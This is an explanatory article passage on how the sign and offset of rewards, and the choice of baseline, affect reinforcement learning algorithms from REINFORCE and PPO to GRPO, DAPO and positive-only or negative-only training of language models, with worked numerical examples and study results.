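Removing the positive sign barely reduced performance. The second and third rewards both use 0 and −1, but their results differ greatly because they assign the −1 to different situations. The last two rewards differ only by a constant and gave similar results. The sign therefore explains little of the difference in results between the five original rewards.

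Bates and colleagues conclude that agents learned better from the sparse rewards because of their structure. "Sparse" is used unusually here, since a good defender earns the +1 on nearly every step. The dense rewards were also larger in magnitude, down to −50 per step in the largest network, and large rewards can disrupt PPO regardless of their structure.

### When two networks share a limit

Bates and colleagues then tested a wider range of constants and at first found that the choice had a large effect. This effect came from how the software limits each update. Low or high starting values don't make untried actions attractive in PPO the way they do in Q-learning, because PPO chooses actions with a policy network and uses its value estimates only as a baseline.

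The standard implementation adjusts the policy and the value estimates together and limits the combined size of the two adjustments. If the combined size exceeds the limit, the software shrinks both by the same factor. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the policy adjustment is 0.4. If the value adjustment is 0.3, the combined size is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$, and both go through unchanged. If the value adjustment is 10, the software shrinks both to about a twentieth of their size, and the policy moves by only 0.02. A shifted reward moves the true values away from the network's starting estimates, so the value estimates need large corrections and the policy hardly learns.

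Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the value estimates separate networks with separate limits, and tuned some other settings. They trained agents again on the network of 10 nodes with decoys:

| Reward if safe, if compromised | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| 1, 0 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 2.69 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.40 |
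| 0, −1 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 2.67 |
| −0.5, −1.5 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 4.98 |

Most of the differences are now small and follow no clear pattern, although the largest negative shift still did worst when the order was random. Training adjusted the value estimates least, relative to the policy, when the rewards were 1 and 0. With those rewards, a permanently compromised network has a value of 0, which matches the initial estimates. Bates and colleagues suggest that this is why the original sparse positive reward works well without changes to the algorithm.

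### A penalty reserved for disaster

The sparse negative reward did badly because it gives the defender less feedback as the defender improves. A defender that loses the whole network in half of its episodes receives a penalty in about 500 of every 1,000. Once it loses the network in only one episode out of 500, it receives a penalty in about two of every 1,000. The rest all return 0, whether the attacker held one node or all but one.

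When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on this reward earned an average of 0.0 per episode, the highest return it allows. Yet an average of 9.3 nodes were compromised, in networks that averaged about 17 nodes. The defenders had nothing left to learn from the reward, although they were protecting the network poorly. An agent that receives 0 when the network is safe and −1 when it is compromised also stops receiving penalties if it becomes good enough, but by then the network is safe.

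A second simulator, MiniCAGE, models a company network with 13 computers and a choice of 145 defensive actions. Here the sparse negative reward gives −1 only when the attacker disrupts the main server. Defenders trained on it let this happen 4.9 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for those trained on the sparse positive reward, which does not depend on such disruption. The penalty had therefore not become rare in this case. But the attacker reaches the server only after a chain of break-ins, and the negative reward gives the defender no information about the earlier ones. The sparse positive reward changes when the attacker gets beyond the ordinary users' computers.

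A severe penalty can work if smaller penalties mark the steps leading to it. MiniCAGE's standard reward subtracts 10 for a disruption of the server and smaller amounts for compromised computers along the way. Defenders trained on it allowed only 0.03 disruptions per episode, the best result of all, but averaged slightly more compromised computers than those trained on the sparse positive reward (1.41 against 1.29). The standard reward also subtracts 1 for restoring a computer, yet its defenders did this 86 times per episode, compared with 66 under the sparse positive reward, which has no such penalty. Bates and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged defenders from restoring ordinary users' computers, so they let the attacker advance and then had to restore more important machines.

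Bates and colleagues advise against rewards that depend only on the bad outcome, but they don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. Both simulators simplify real networks, where attackers adapt and don't wait for their turn. Other algorithms and other dense rewards might give different results. How well the sparse positive reward works also depends on where an episode begins. The defender starts with a network that is safe or nearly safe, so it can earn +1 at once and then has to learn how to keep earning it. The car in the valley starts far from its goal and learns nothing from a reward of +1 at the top until it gets there.

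## Raising, ignoring and lowering the probability of an action

A *policy gradient* method changes the probabilities of actions directly, much as MENACE changed the mix of beads in a box, whereas Q-learning works through value estimates. REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient method, and PPO and GRPO are others. Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that REINFORCE, on average, changes the agent's policy in a direction that increases its expected reward.

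### One update, three rewards

Suppose an agent keeps a score $\theta_a$ for each action $a$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

If action $a$ earns $R(a)$, the expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)R(a)$. To increase $J$, the agent needs to know how $J$ changes with each score. The rewards are fixed, so only the probabilities change:

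$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = \sum_a R(a)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial\theta} = \sum_a \pi(a)\left[R(a)\,\frac{\partial \log\pi(a)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The first sum is no use to the agent, because it contains the rewards of actions the agent didn't take. The second sum is the same quantity, rewritten with the rule that the derivative of $\log\pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. It is an average of the bracket in which each action counts as often as the agent takes it. So the agent can take one action $A$, receive $R$, and use the bracket for that action alone. A single update may point the wrong way, but the average over many updates is correct:

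$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\frac{\partial \log\pi(A)}{\partial\theta}$$

With softmax, the derivative is $1-\pi(A)$ for the score of the action taken and $-\pi(b)$ for the score of every other action $b$.

Take three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, and suppose the agent takes the first. A reward of +1 changes the scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ to the power of its change, which gives 0.82, 0.22 and 0.16, and divide by their sum of 1.21:

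| Reward | Changes in the scores | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| −1 | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 | 0.32, 0.43, 0.26 |

A positive reward makes the action more likely, a zero reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a penalty makes the action less likely. The probability lost after a penalty moves to the other actions. Most of it goes to the second action because that action was already more likely than the third, although the agent has no evidence that it is better.

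In a task with many steps, Williams's episodic version multiplies the final reward by the sum of these derivatives over all steps. Every action in the episode therefore gets the same credit or blame, which makes learning slow.

### If every reward is positive

Now let the three actions earn 1, 2 and 3. The first is the worst, but the agent raises its probability every time it takes it. It can still learn to avoid it, because it raises the other two by more:

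| Action taken | How often | Reward | Change in the first action's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Second | 30% | 2 | −1.0 |
| Third | 20% | 3 | −1.5 |

On average, the first action's score changes by 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.30 = −0.35, while the scores of the second and third rise by 0.09 and 0.26. This depends on the agent taking the better actions. If it happens to take the first action several times in a row, that action becomes more likely each time, and the others get fewer chances to overtake it.

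If we subtract 4 from every reward, the actions earn −3, −2 and −1. The agent now lowers the probability of whichever action it takes, even the best one, but the average changes are still −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26.

The averages stay the same because a constant reward cancels out. If all three actions earned 1, the first action's score would rise by 0.5 in half of the updates and fall by 0.5 in the other half. A designer can therefore replace $R$ with $R-b$, where the *baseline* $b$ is any value that doesn't depend on the action just taken. A natural choice is the average reward, here 1.7. The three rewards then become −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3, so the agent lowers the probability of the worst action when it takes it and raises the probability of either of the other two when it takes them. The difference $R-b$ is called the *advantage*, and its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the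 probability of the action taken.

Williams discusses using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, as Michie did in his revised program. When there are two possible outputs and the baseline lies between their rewards, every update favours the better output. He describes learning with always-positive rewards and no baseline as a biased random walk that can end at the worse output. He saw a similar failure in simulations where the agent chose a number by sampling from a bell curve and learned both the centre and the width of the curve. With non-negative rewards and no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre had reached a peak of the reward, so the agent stopped searching too early.

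### Baselines that change the destination

The usual reason for using a baseline is that it reduces *variance*, the amount by which updates differ by chance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) showed that a baseline can also determine which policy the agent ends up with. The paper mostly studied the *natural* policy gradient. With softmax, this variant divides the update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions get large changes.

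In the simplest test, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns these rewards into 2 and 1, so the agent reinforces both actions. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, from the lowest rate to the highest. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, every update favours the better action, so no run can get stuck on the worse one.

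In a second test, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent starts out choosing them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so at first it usually takes the worst one. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline with the least variance, then also tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which have the same variance as each other. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With each of the other two baselines, some runs got stuck on the second-best action.

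When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent repeats whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. The agent tries other actions when the baseline is high, because most rewards then fall below it. Optimistic starting values in Q-learning have the same effect, although here the agent has no value estimates for individual actions. For the task with three actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the minimum-variance baseline can make the agent settle permanently on a wrong action. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards has higher variance, but it leads the agent to the best action with certainty, because only that action has a positive advantage.

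In the next experiment, an agent explored four connected rooms containing goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the furthest room. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned higher returns, but they kept varying their actions and never quite reached the best policy.

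The trouble arises because the agent's policy determines which actions it learns from. Chung and colleagues proved that in one-step tasks any bounded baseline leads to the best action if a separate rule selects every action often enough and the update corrects for how often each was selected. They also showed that ordinary REINFORCE eventually finds the better action in the two-action task, whichever fixed baseline it uses, but this can take a long time. When the agent takes an action that has a probability of 0.99, that action's score changes by only 0.01 per unit of reward.

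*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that the natural policy gradient does reach the best policy if the baseline is the value of the state, meaning the expected reward under the current policy. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. Lower variance can't be the reason it works, because the variance of the updates has no upper limit with or without this baseline.

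These results bear on an argument that adding a constant to every reward may change how an agent behaves in new situations. According to this argument, the constant doesn't change the best policy, but real agents seldom reach that policy. Rewarding a robot for fetching juice strengthens whatever in its network made it approach the juice, which may lead it to approach juice elsewhere. Penalising it weakens the same tendency. Suppose one robot gets +3 for juice and +1 for water, while another gets −1 and −3. The two might make the same choices in training but behave differently in a kitchen they haven't seen.

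The first half of this is well supported, since Chung's agents ended up with different policies for this reason. But the average update is the same for both robots, even when one network controls many situations, so the difference must come from which actions they happen to try early on and what follows. A baseline that tracks the average reward removes most of this difference. If the robot picks juice and water equally often, the baseline turns both sets of rewards into +1 and −1. The sign of the advantage then matters, rather than the sign of the reward. The second half, about behaviour in new kitchens, is a plausible guess that none of these experiments tested.

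If the robot can stay out of the kitchen, the constant changes the best policy, as it does when an agent can end its episode.

### How GRPO grades a group

A language model that answers mathematics problems needs a different baseline for each problem, because a correct answer is an achievement on a hard problem and routine on an easy one. PPO uses its value estimates for this. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average reward of the group of answers it samples for that problem. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their average:

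$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$, so a sensible first step in a failed answer shares the blame.

Suppose the model gives 8 answers and 2 are correct. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantages are 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for an incorrect one. If incorrect answers earn −1 instead, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, but the advantages are still 1.5/0.866 = +1.73 and −0.5/0.866 = −0.58. Rewards of 100 and 99 would give the same result. With only two possible rewards, GRPO's advantages depend on which reward is higher, but not on the values themselves. With a third reward, such as one for "I don't know", the spacing between the rewards would also affect the advantages.

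*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that it is harmless for a group's mean to include the reward of the answer being judged. This would normally be a problem, because a baseline must not depend on the action taken, but here it only scales the result. In a group of 8, subtracting the mean of all the rewards gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the mean of the other seven would give.

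They also worked out how strongly each group changes the model. The update moves it towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones, and for rewards of 1 and 0 the strength of the move equals the standard deviation:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Strength of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
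| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

On a hard problem, a rare success gets a strong push up. On an easy one, a rare failure gets a strong push down.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The strengths then shrink to 0.11, 0.19 and 0.25 for one, two and four correct answers, so very hard and very easy problems count for less relative to those in the middle. Using −1 instead of 0 for failures also now makes a difference, because it doubles every advantage, which is equivalent to doubling the learning rate.

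Any correct final answer gets a positive advantage, even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training still favors good reasoning. Suppose half of the answers contain sound reasoning, which is followed by a correct result 90% of the time, and the rest contain flawed reasoning, which is followed by one 30% of the time. In a large group, 60% of the answers are correct, and the advantages are +0.82 for a correct answer and −1.22 for an incorrect one. Flawed reasoning gets +0.82 in 30% of cases and −1.22 in the other 70%, an average of −0.61. Sound reasoning averages +0.61. The proof requires large groups, sound reasoning that succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, and at least some variation in the rewards.

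### When every answer gets the same reward

If all 8 answers fail, every advantage is zero, whether the designer marks a failure as 0 or −1. The same happened when Shao and colleagues gave every answer a reward of 0. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero here, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines the advantages as zero. The rewards then have no effect, though some versions of GRPO still penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. With eight rewards of −1, REINFORCE without a baseline would lower the probability of all eight answers.

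If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 8 answers, this probability is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per problem, which lowers the 66% to about 4% but takes eight times as much computation. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous.

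With a small set of problems, identical rewards within groups might stop learning altogether. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and only began to learn when the set grew to 1,000. Identical rewards would explain this, since a group in which every answer is unsafe doesn't push the model towards safety. But the study didn't count how many groups had identical rewards.

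The simplest response is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling problems until it has a full batch in which every group contains both correct and incorrect answers. Without this step, the useful part of each batch shrank during training, because the model got every answer right on more and more problems. Adding the step raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the changes tested. The changes were added one after another, so it isn't clear how much this one would contribute alone. DAPO gives correct answers +1 and incorrect answers −1, which with GRPO's normalisation has the same effect as 1 and 0.

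Discarding groups wastes the answers in them. *Prompt replay* (2026) instead stores problems that recently produced mixed results and reuses them with new answers. The model improved faster at first but ended up no better than with ordinary training. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts how randomly the model samples its answers based on each problem's history, so that problems that have stopped producing mixed results may produce them again.

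Other methods extract a signal from the unanimous groups themselves. RL-ZVP, as described in *EP-GRPO* (2026), gives tokens a non-zero advantage based on how uncertain the model was when it chose them. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains a model that also gets feedback on each token from a stronger teacher model. When all the model's answers to a problem fail, this feedback is strongly negative and doesn't point to a solution, so the method adds correct answers that the teacher wrote in advance and trains on them as if each token had an advantage of +1.

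*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made the smallest change. It dropped the group average and gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. This amounts to REINFORCE with those two rewards and no baseline, or with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. When every answer in a group is wrong, training now lowers the probability of all of them, which leaves more probability for the answers the model didn't sample, including correct ones. Nie and colleagues proved that, on average, this raises the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer, provided the model can produce one.

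They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It solved 25.5% of the test problems before training, and after 200 steps it solved:

| Answers per problem | Advantage relative to the group | Fixed advantage of +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

In one of the runs with four answers and group averages, 69% of the groups were unanimous, and most of those were unanimous failures. Both this and the recovery with eight answers fit the explanation. The gap of 45 points therefore reflects the use of very small groups more than a general problem with group averages, and doubling the group size helped slightly more than changing the advantage. Results with the fixed advantage also varied widely, from 64.6% to 90.1% over seven runs with four answers.

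The starting score is suspiciously low, since DeepSeekMath's smaller model reached 88.2% on the same test in 2024. Some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Nie and colleagues found that the chance of solving a problem in one try rose by 11.9 points, but the chance of solving it in 100 tries rose by only 2.2. Training mostly helped the model find solutions it could already produce in fewer tries. Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with DAPO's.

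With a fixed baseline of zero, the choice between 0 and −1 for a failure matters again. If all eight answers in a group fail, a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, while a reward of −1 pushes down the probability of every answer.

### Algorithms that do restrict the sign

REINFORCE accepts any number as a reward, but several other methods don't. The oldest are *learning automata*, simple programs that store the probability of each action directly. The *linear reward-inaction* automaton receives either 1 or 0. After a 1, it moves the probability $p$ of the action taken a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 1, and after a 0 it does nothing. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6$, a success raises $p$ to 0.64. The rule is

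$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,r\,(1-p)$$

With a reward of −1, the formula can produce a negative probability. For example, if $p = 0.05$, it gives 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045. REINFORCE with softmax avoids this because the scores can take any value and softmax always converts them to probabilities between 0 and 1.

Williams showed that the version with two actions is a special case of REINFORCE with no baseline. On average it moves towards the better action, but it always ends up choosing one action forever, which may be the worse one. Gardner's hexapawn machine did the opposite and learned only from losses.

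The *associative reward-penalty* rule also takes rewards between 0 and 1, but it treats 0 as a penalty. If there are two actions and the chosen one has probability $p$, a reward of 1 raises its score by $\alpha(1-p)$ and a reward of 0 lowers it by $\alpha\lambda p$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of failures. With $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6$, success adds 0.4 and failure subtracts 0.06. With $\lambda = 0$, failures have no effect and the rule becomes reward-inaction. Williams reports that on some network tasks REINFORCE needed carefully chosen rewards to find a solution, while the reward-penalty rule generally succeeded with simpler ones.

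*Reward-weighted regression*, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal proposed in 2007 for controlling robots, fits the policy to the robot's past actions, weighting each action based on its reward. Suppose a robot throws a ball with a force of 2 and earns a reward of 1, then throws with a force of 4 and earns 3. Using the rewards directly as weights gives a new average force of (1 × 2 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3.5. With rewards of −1 and 1, the weights would add up to zero and the average would be undefined, so the weights must not be negative.

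Adding a constant to all rewards changes the result of this method. For example, adding 10 to both rewards gives weights of 11 and 13 and an average force of 3.08, so the robot hardly learns which throw was better. Using $e^R$ as the weight solves both problems. It is positive for every reward, and adding a constant to all rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the average.

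*Control as inference*, as formulated in Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, instead requires rewards to be zero or negative. It chooses actions by inferring which ones the agent probably took, given that every step was "optimal". The probability that a step with reward $r$ is optimal is $e^{r}$. Rewards of 0, −1 and −2 give probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, but a reward of +1 would give 2.72, and a probability can't exceed 1. The designer can meet the requirement by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, which can change the agent's behavior only if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

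*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* is a version of reward-inaction for language models. The model answers a set of problems, a checker discards the incorrect answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Correct answers have a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. If the current model generates the answers, this is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Training never directly lowers the probability of an answer, and a problem that the model always fails contributes nothing.

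*DeepSeekMath* compared this approach with GRPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training on fresh successes did much better than training on successes collected once at the start, although the two were level early on, when the model had changed little. GRPO did better than both on two mathematics benchmarks. The paper attributes this to GRPO's ability to penalise answers and to vary how much it raises or lowers each answer's probability. But GRPO used graded scores from a trained network, while the other methods used only whether an answer was correct, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

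## Training language models on successes or on failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of what penalties contribute. They trained one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones. "Negative reinforcement" in the title again means penalties.

Zhu and colleagues started from the usual rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer minus the probability of an incorrect one. Positive-only training keeps the first term and ignores incorrect answers, while negative-only training keeps the second and ignores correct ones. The training set was 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, and the model gave 8 answers to each problem. They had to switch off the usual normalisation of rewards,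 because subtracting the average from rewards that are all +1 or all −1 makes every reward zero.

They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, and Pass@k for a large k shows how many problems it can solve at all. A problem that the model solves in 8 of 256 attempts counts 3% towards Pass@1, 23% towards Pass@8 and 100% towards Pass@256. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Shao and colleagues had trained with coin-toss rewards, gave these results on the MATH test problems:

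| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO did using both right and wrong answers. Training only with rewards for right answers did slightly worse on Pass@1 and lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before training.

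Positive-only training had the best Pass@1 on two smaller tests, the competitions AIME 2025 (11.6%, against 10.0% for negative-only training) and AMC23 (62.6% against 60.9%), but it again fell behind at Pass@256. On AIME 2025, negative-only training reached a Pass@256 of 53.3% and the untrained model 46.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems (16 solved against 14).

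### How a penalty spreads probability

A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. Each token is an action in the REINFORCE update, so a reward or penalty changes the score of the chosen token $y$ in proportion to $1-\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the token's probability.

Suppose the model has four ways to continue a solution. A and D lead to wrong answers, while B and C are different methods that both lead to the right one. With a learning rate of 1, a single update gives:

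| Next token | Before | After a penalty for A | After a reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 32% | 28% |
| B (right) | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| C (also right) | 15% | 19% | 12% |
| D (wrong, unlikely) | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Most of the 18 points that A loses go to B and C, which the model already favoured. Rewarding B moves more probability to a right answer, but it lowers the probability of the wrong tokens and of C, which is also right. If the model keeps finding B, it will stop using the other method.

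Zhu and colleagues use this calculation to explain their results. They also tracked the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens. Entropy dropped quickly in positive-only training and stayed near its starting level in negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

The factor $1-\pi_y$ also limits the damage that penalties do to ordinary language. A wrong solution contains many words that are appropriate in context. If the model gives such a word a probability of 99%, a penalty lowers its score by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a word at 50%. An entropy bonus, another common way to keep a model's answers varied, lowers the most probable tokens whether or not they are appropriate, and can make rare nonsense tokens more likely.

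### The same objective twice

This explains single updates, but averaged over all the answers a model might give, positive-only and negative-only training produce the same update. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for incorrect answers raises the total for correct ones by the same amount. Positive-only training amounts to using rewards of 1 and 0, and negative-only training to using rewards of 0 and −1, so the two differ by a reward shift. This shift can't favour long or short answers because each answer gets a single reward, whatever its length. In the example above, both methods change the scores of A, B, C and D on average by −0.225, +0.165, +0.083 and −0.023.

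The difference must therefore come from chance differences in which answers the model samples, or from details of the training software such as clipping. Chance alone can greatly reduce variety. Suppose the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem and uses method B for 60% of its answers and method C for 40%. Negative-only training leaves these probabilities unchanged. Positive-only training still rewards whichever method the model samples, so one answer using B raises B's probability to 77%, while one using C lowers it to 31%. The changes in score cancel out on average, but the probabilities still change randomly. They change most slowly near 0 and 1, because the model then rarely samples the less likely method, so the model tends to get stuck using mostly one method.

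Seen this way, the methods differ in their baseline. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, each method corresponds to a fixed baseline, apart from a constant factor in the size of the update:

| Training | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of an incorrect answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both signs equally | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted | +0.1 | −1 | 0.91 |
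| Negative-only | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues' results follow the pattern that Chung and colleagues found in small tasks, where low baselines made agents commit to an action early and high baselines kept them trying others.

Zhu and colleagues proposed the weighted version in the table, which keeps a tenth of the reward for correct answers and the full penalty for incorrect ones. On MATH it equalled PPO's Pass@1 of 76.6 and reached 96.7 at Pass@256. Over hundreds of updates, the negative-only model got noticeably worse, while the weighted one did not. They conclude that penalties alone may not preserve a model's knowledge in the long run.

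### What the model already knew

A penalty shifts probability to other answers according to how likely the model already was to give them, so it works best on a model that is already likely to produce good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues' results with their other model, Qwen3-4B, illustrate this. In its "thinking" mode, the model writes out long reasoning and solves 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt. They trained it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, so both mostly recovered an ability the model already had. Positive-only training brought no improvement and made Pass@k on MATH considerably worse, because it strengthened the model's usual way of answering with thinking switched off.

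Penalizing wrong tokens helps a weaker model less, because it gives the right tokens little probability to begin with. Suppose the right token has a probability of 2%, and three wrong ones have 50%, 30% and 18%. Penalizing the most likely token raises the right one to only 2.2%, but raises the wrong token at 30% to 43%. Rewarding the right token would raise it to 7.3% in one update, but the model samples that token only once in 50 attempts on average.

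Zhu and colleagues used two models, both from the Qwen family, and list this as a limitation. This matters because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained even more from Shao and colleagues' random rewards, so its 12.5-point gain here is weak evidence that the penalties taught it mathematics. The comparison between training methods is stronger evidence, since every method started from the same model and used the same problems.

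### How much weight failures should have

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, tested the balance on computer programming. They trained a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had first taught to reason at length, on 25,000 competition problems. At the start of training it solved about 30% of them. Their AsymGRPO method keeps GRPO's advantages for correct answers and divides those for incorrect answers by a number $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, failures count double. They tested the models on new programming problems from LiveCodeBench and on two mathematics competitions:

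| Test | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, failures doubled | Pass@100, GRPO | Pass@100, failures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Putting extra weight on failures lowered Pass@100 by about two points on every test, whereas penalties preserved performance over many attempts in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The differences on the AIME tests are within the stated margins of error, but the Pass@100 difference on LiveCodeBench is not.

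In both studies, too much weight on successes made entropy collapse, but their conclusions about the benefits of high entropy differ. In Decugis and colleagues' experiments, models trained mainly on failures kept high entropy and improved quickly at first. Their rewards later declined, and their answers became less varied, as measured by how many problems they could solve in 100 attempts (Pass@100). Entropy did not predict Pass@100, since a model can spread its probability over many tokens without finding more solutions.

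Decugis and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's weights. Incorrect programs vary more than correct ones. When an update combines the changes that would make many unrelated failures less likely, most of those changes cancel out. The ones that remain target what the failures share, and mainly make tokens that aren't code less likely. Updates to a model trained mainly on failures therefore kept pointing in almost the same direction. Up to 90% of the change was in the network's last layer, which computes the scores for tokens, compared with less than 10% in balanced training. The model quickly learned to avoid what the failures shared, but then had trouble learning other things.

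Their remedy, FADE, changes the balance between successes and failures during training. It starts by weighting them equally and gives failures more weight, up to 3.3 times as much, when entropy falls below a target. It also gives hard problems more weight early on. On LiveCodeBench it reached 40.7 at Pass@1 and 68.2 at Pass@100. Much of this comes from the focus on hard problems, since a method that made only that change and weighted successes and failures equally reached 40.3 and 66.0. Zhu and colleagues had suggested the opposite order, with training only on failures as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

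These experiments all involve answers that are either right or wrong. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer patients' questions, where an answer can be more or less good. Their reward combines a check of the format, the overlap in wording with a reference answer, the similarity in meaning, and a mark from another language model for the reasoning. An answer counts as positive if its reward is at or above the average for that question and as negative if it is below, so the sign belongs to the advantage and not to the reward. They tested the model on urology questions (RJUA) and general medical ones (CMD), using a language model as the judge of quality:

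| Training | Overlap, RJUA | Judge, RJUA | Overlap, CMD | Judge, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.312 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.649 |
| Positive-only | 0.293 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| Negative-only | 0.327 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.544 |

Positive-only training again lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training raised entropy and lengthened them. Negative-only training gave the best overlap with the reference answers but got the lowest marks from the judge, far below positive-only training on the general questions. A model that only learns what to avoid may therefore stay on topic without giving good advice.

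Zeng and colleagues conclude that training needs both positive and negative signals, and their results mostly support this. Averaged over all three measures, including similarity in meaning, GRPO beat positive-only and negative-only training on the urology questions but only tied with positive-only training on the general ones. On another average, which left out the judge and added the best of 8 answers, negative-only training beat GRPO on the urology questions by 0.662 to 0.655.

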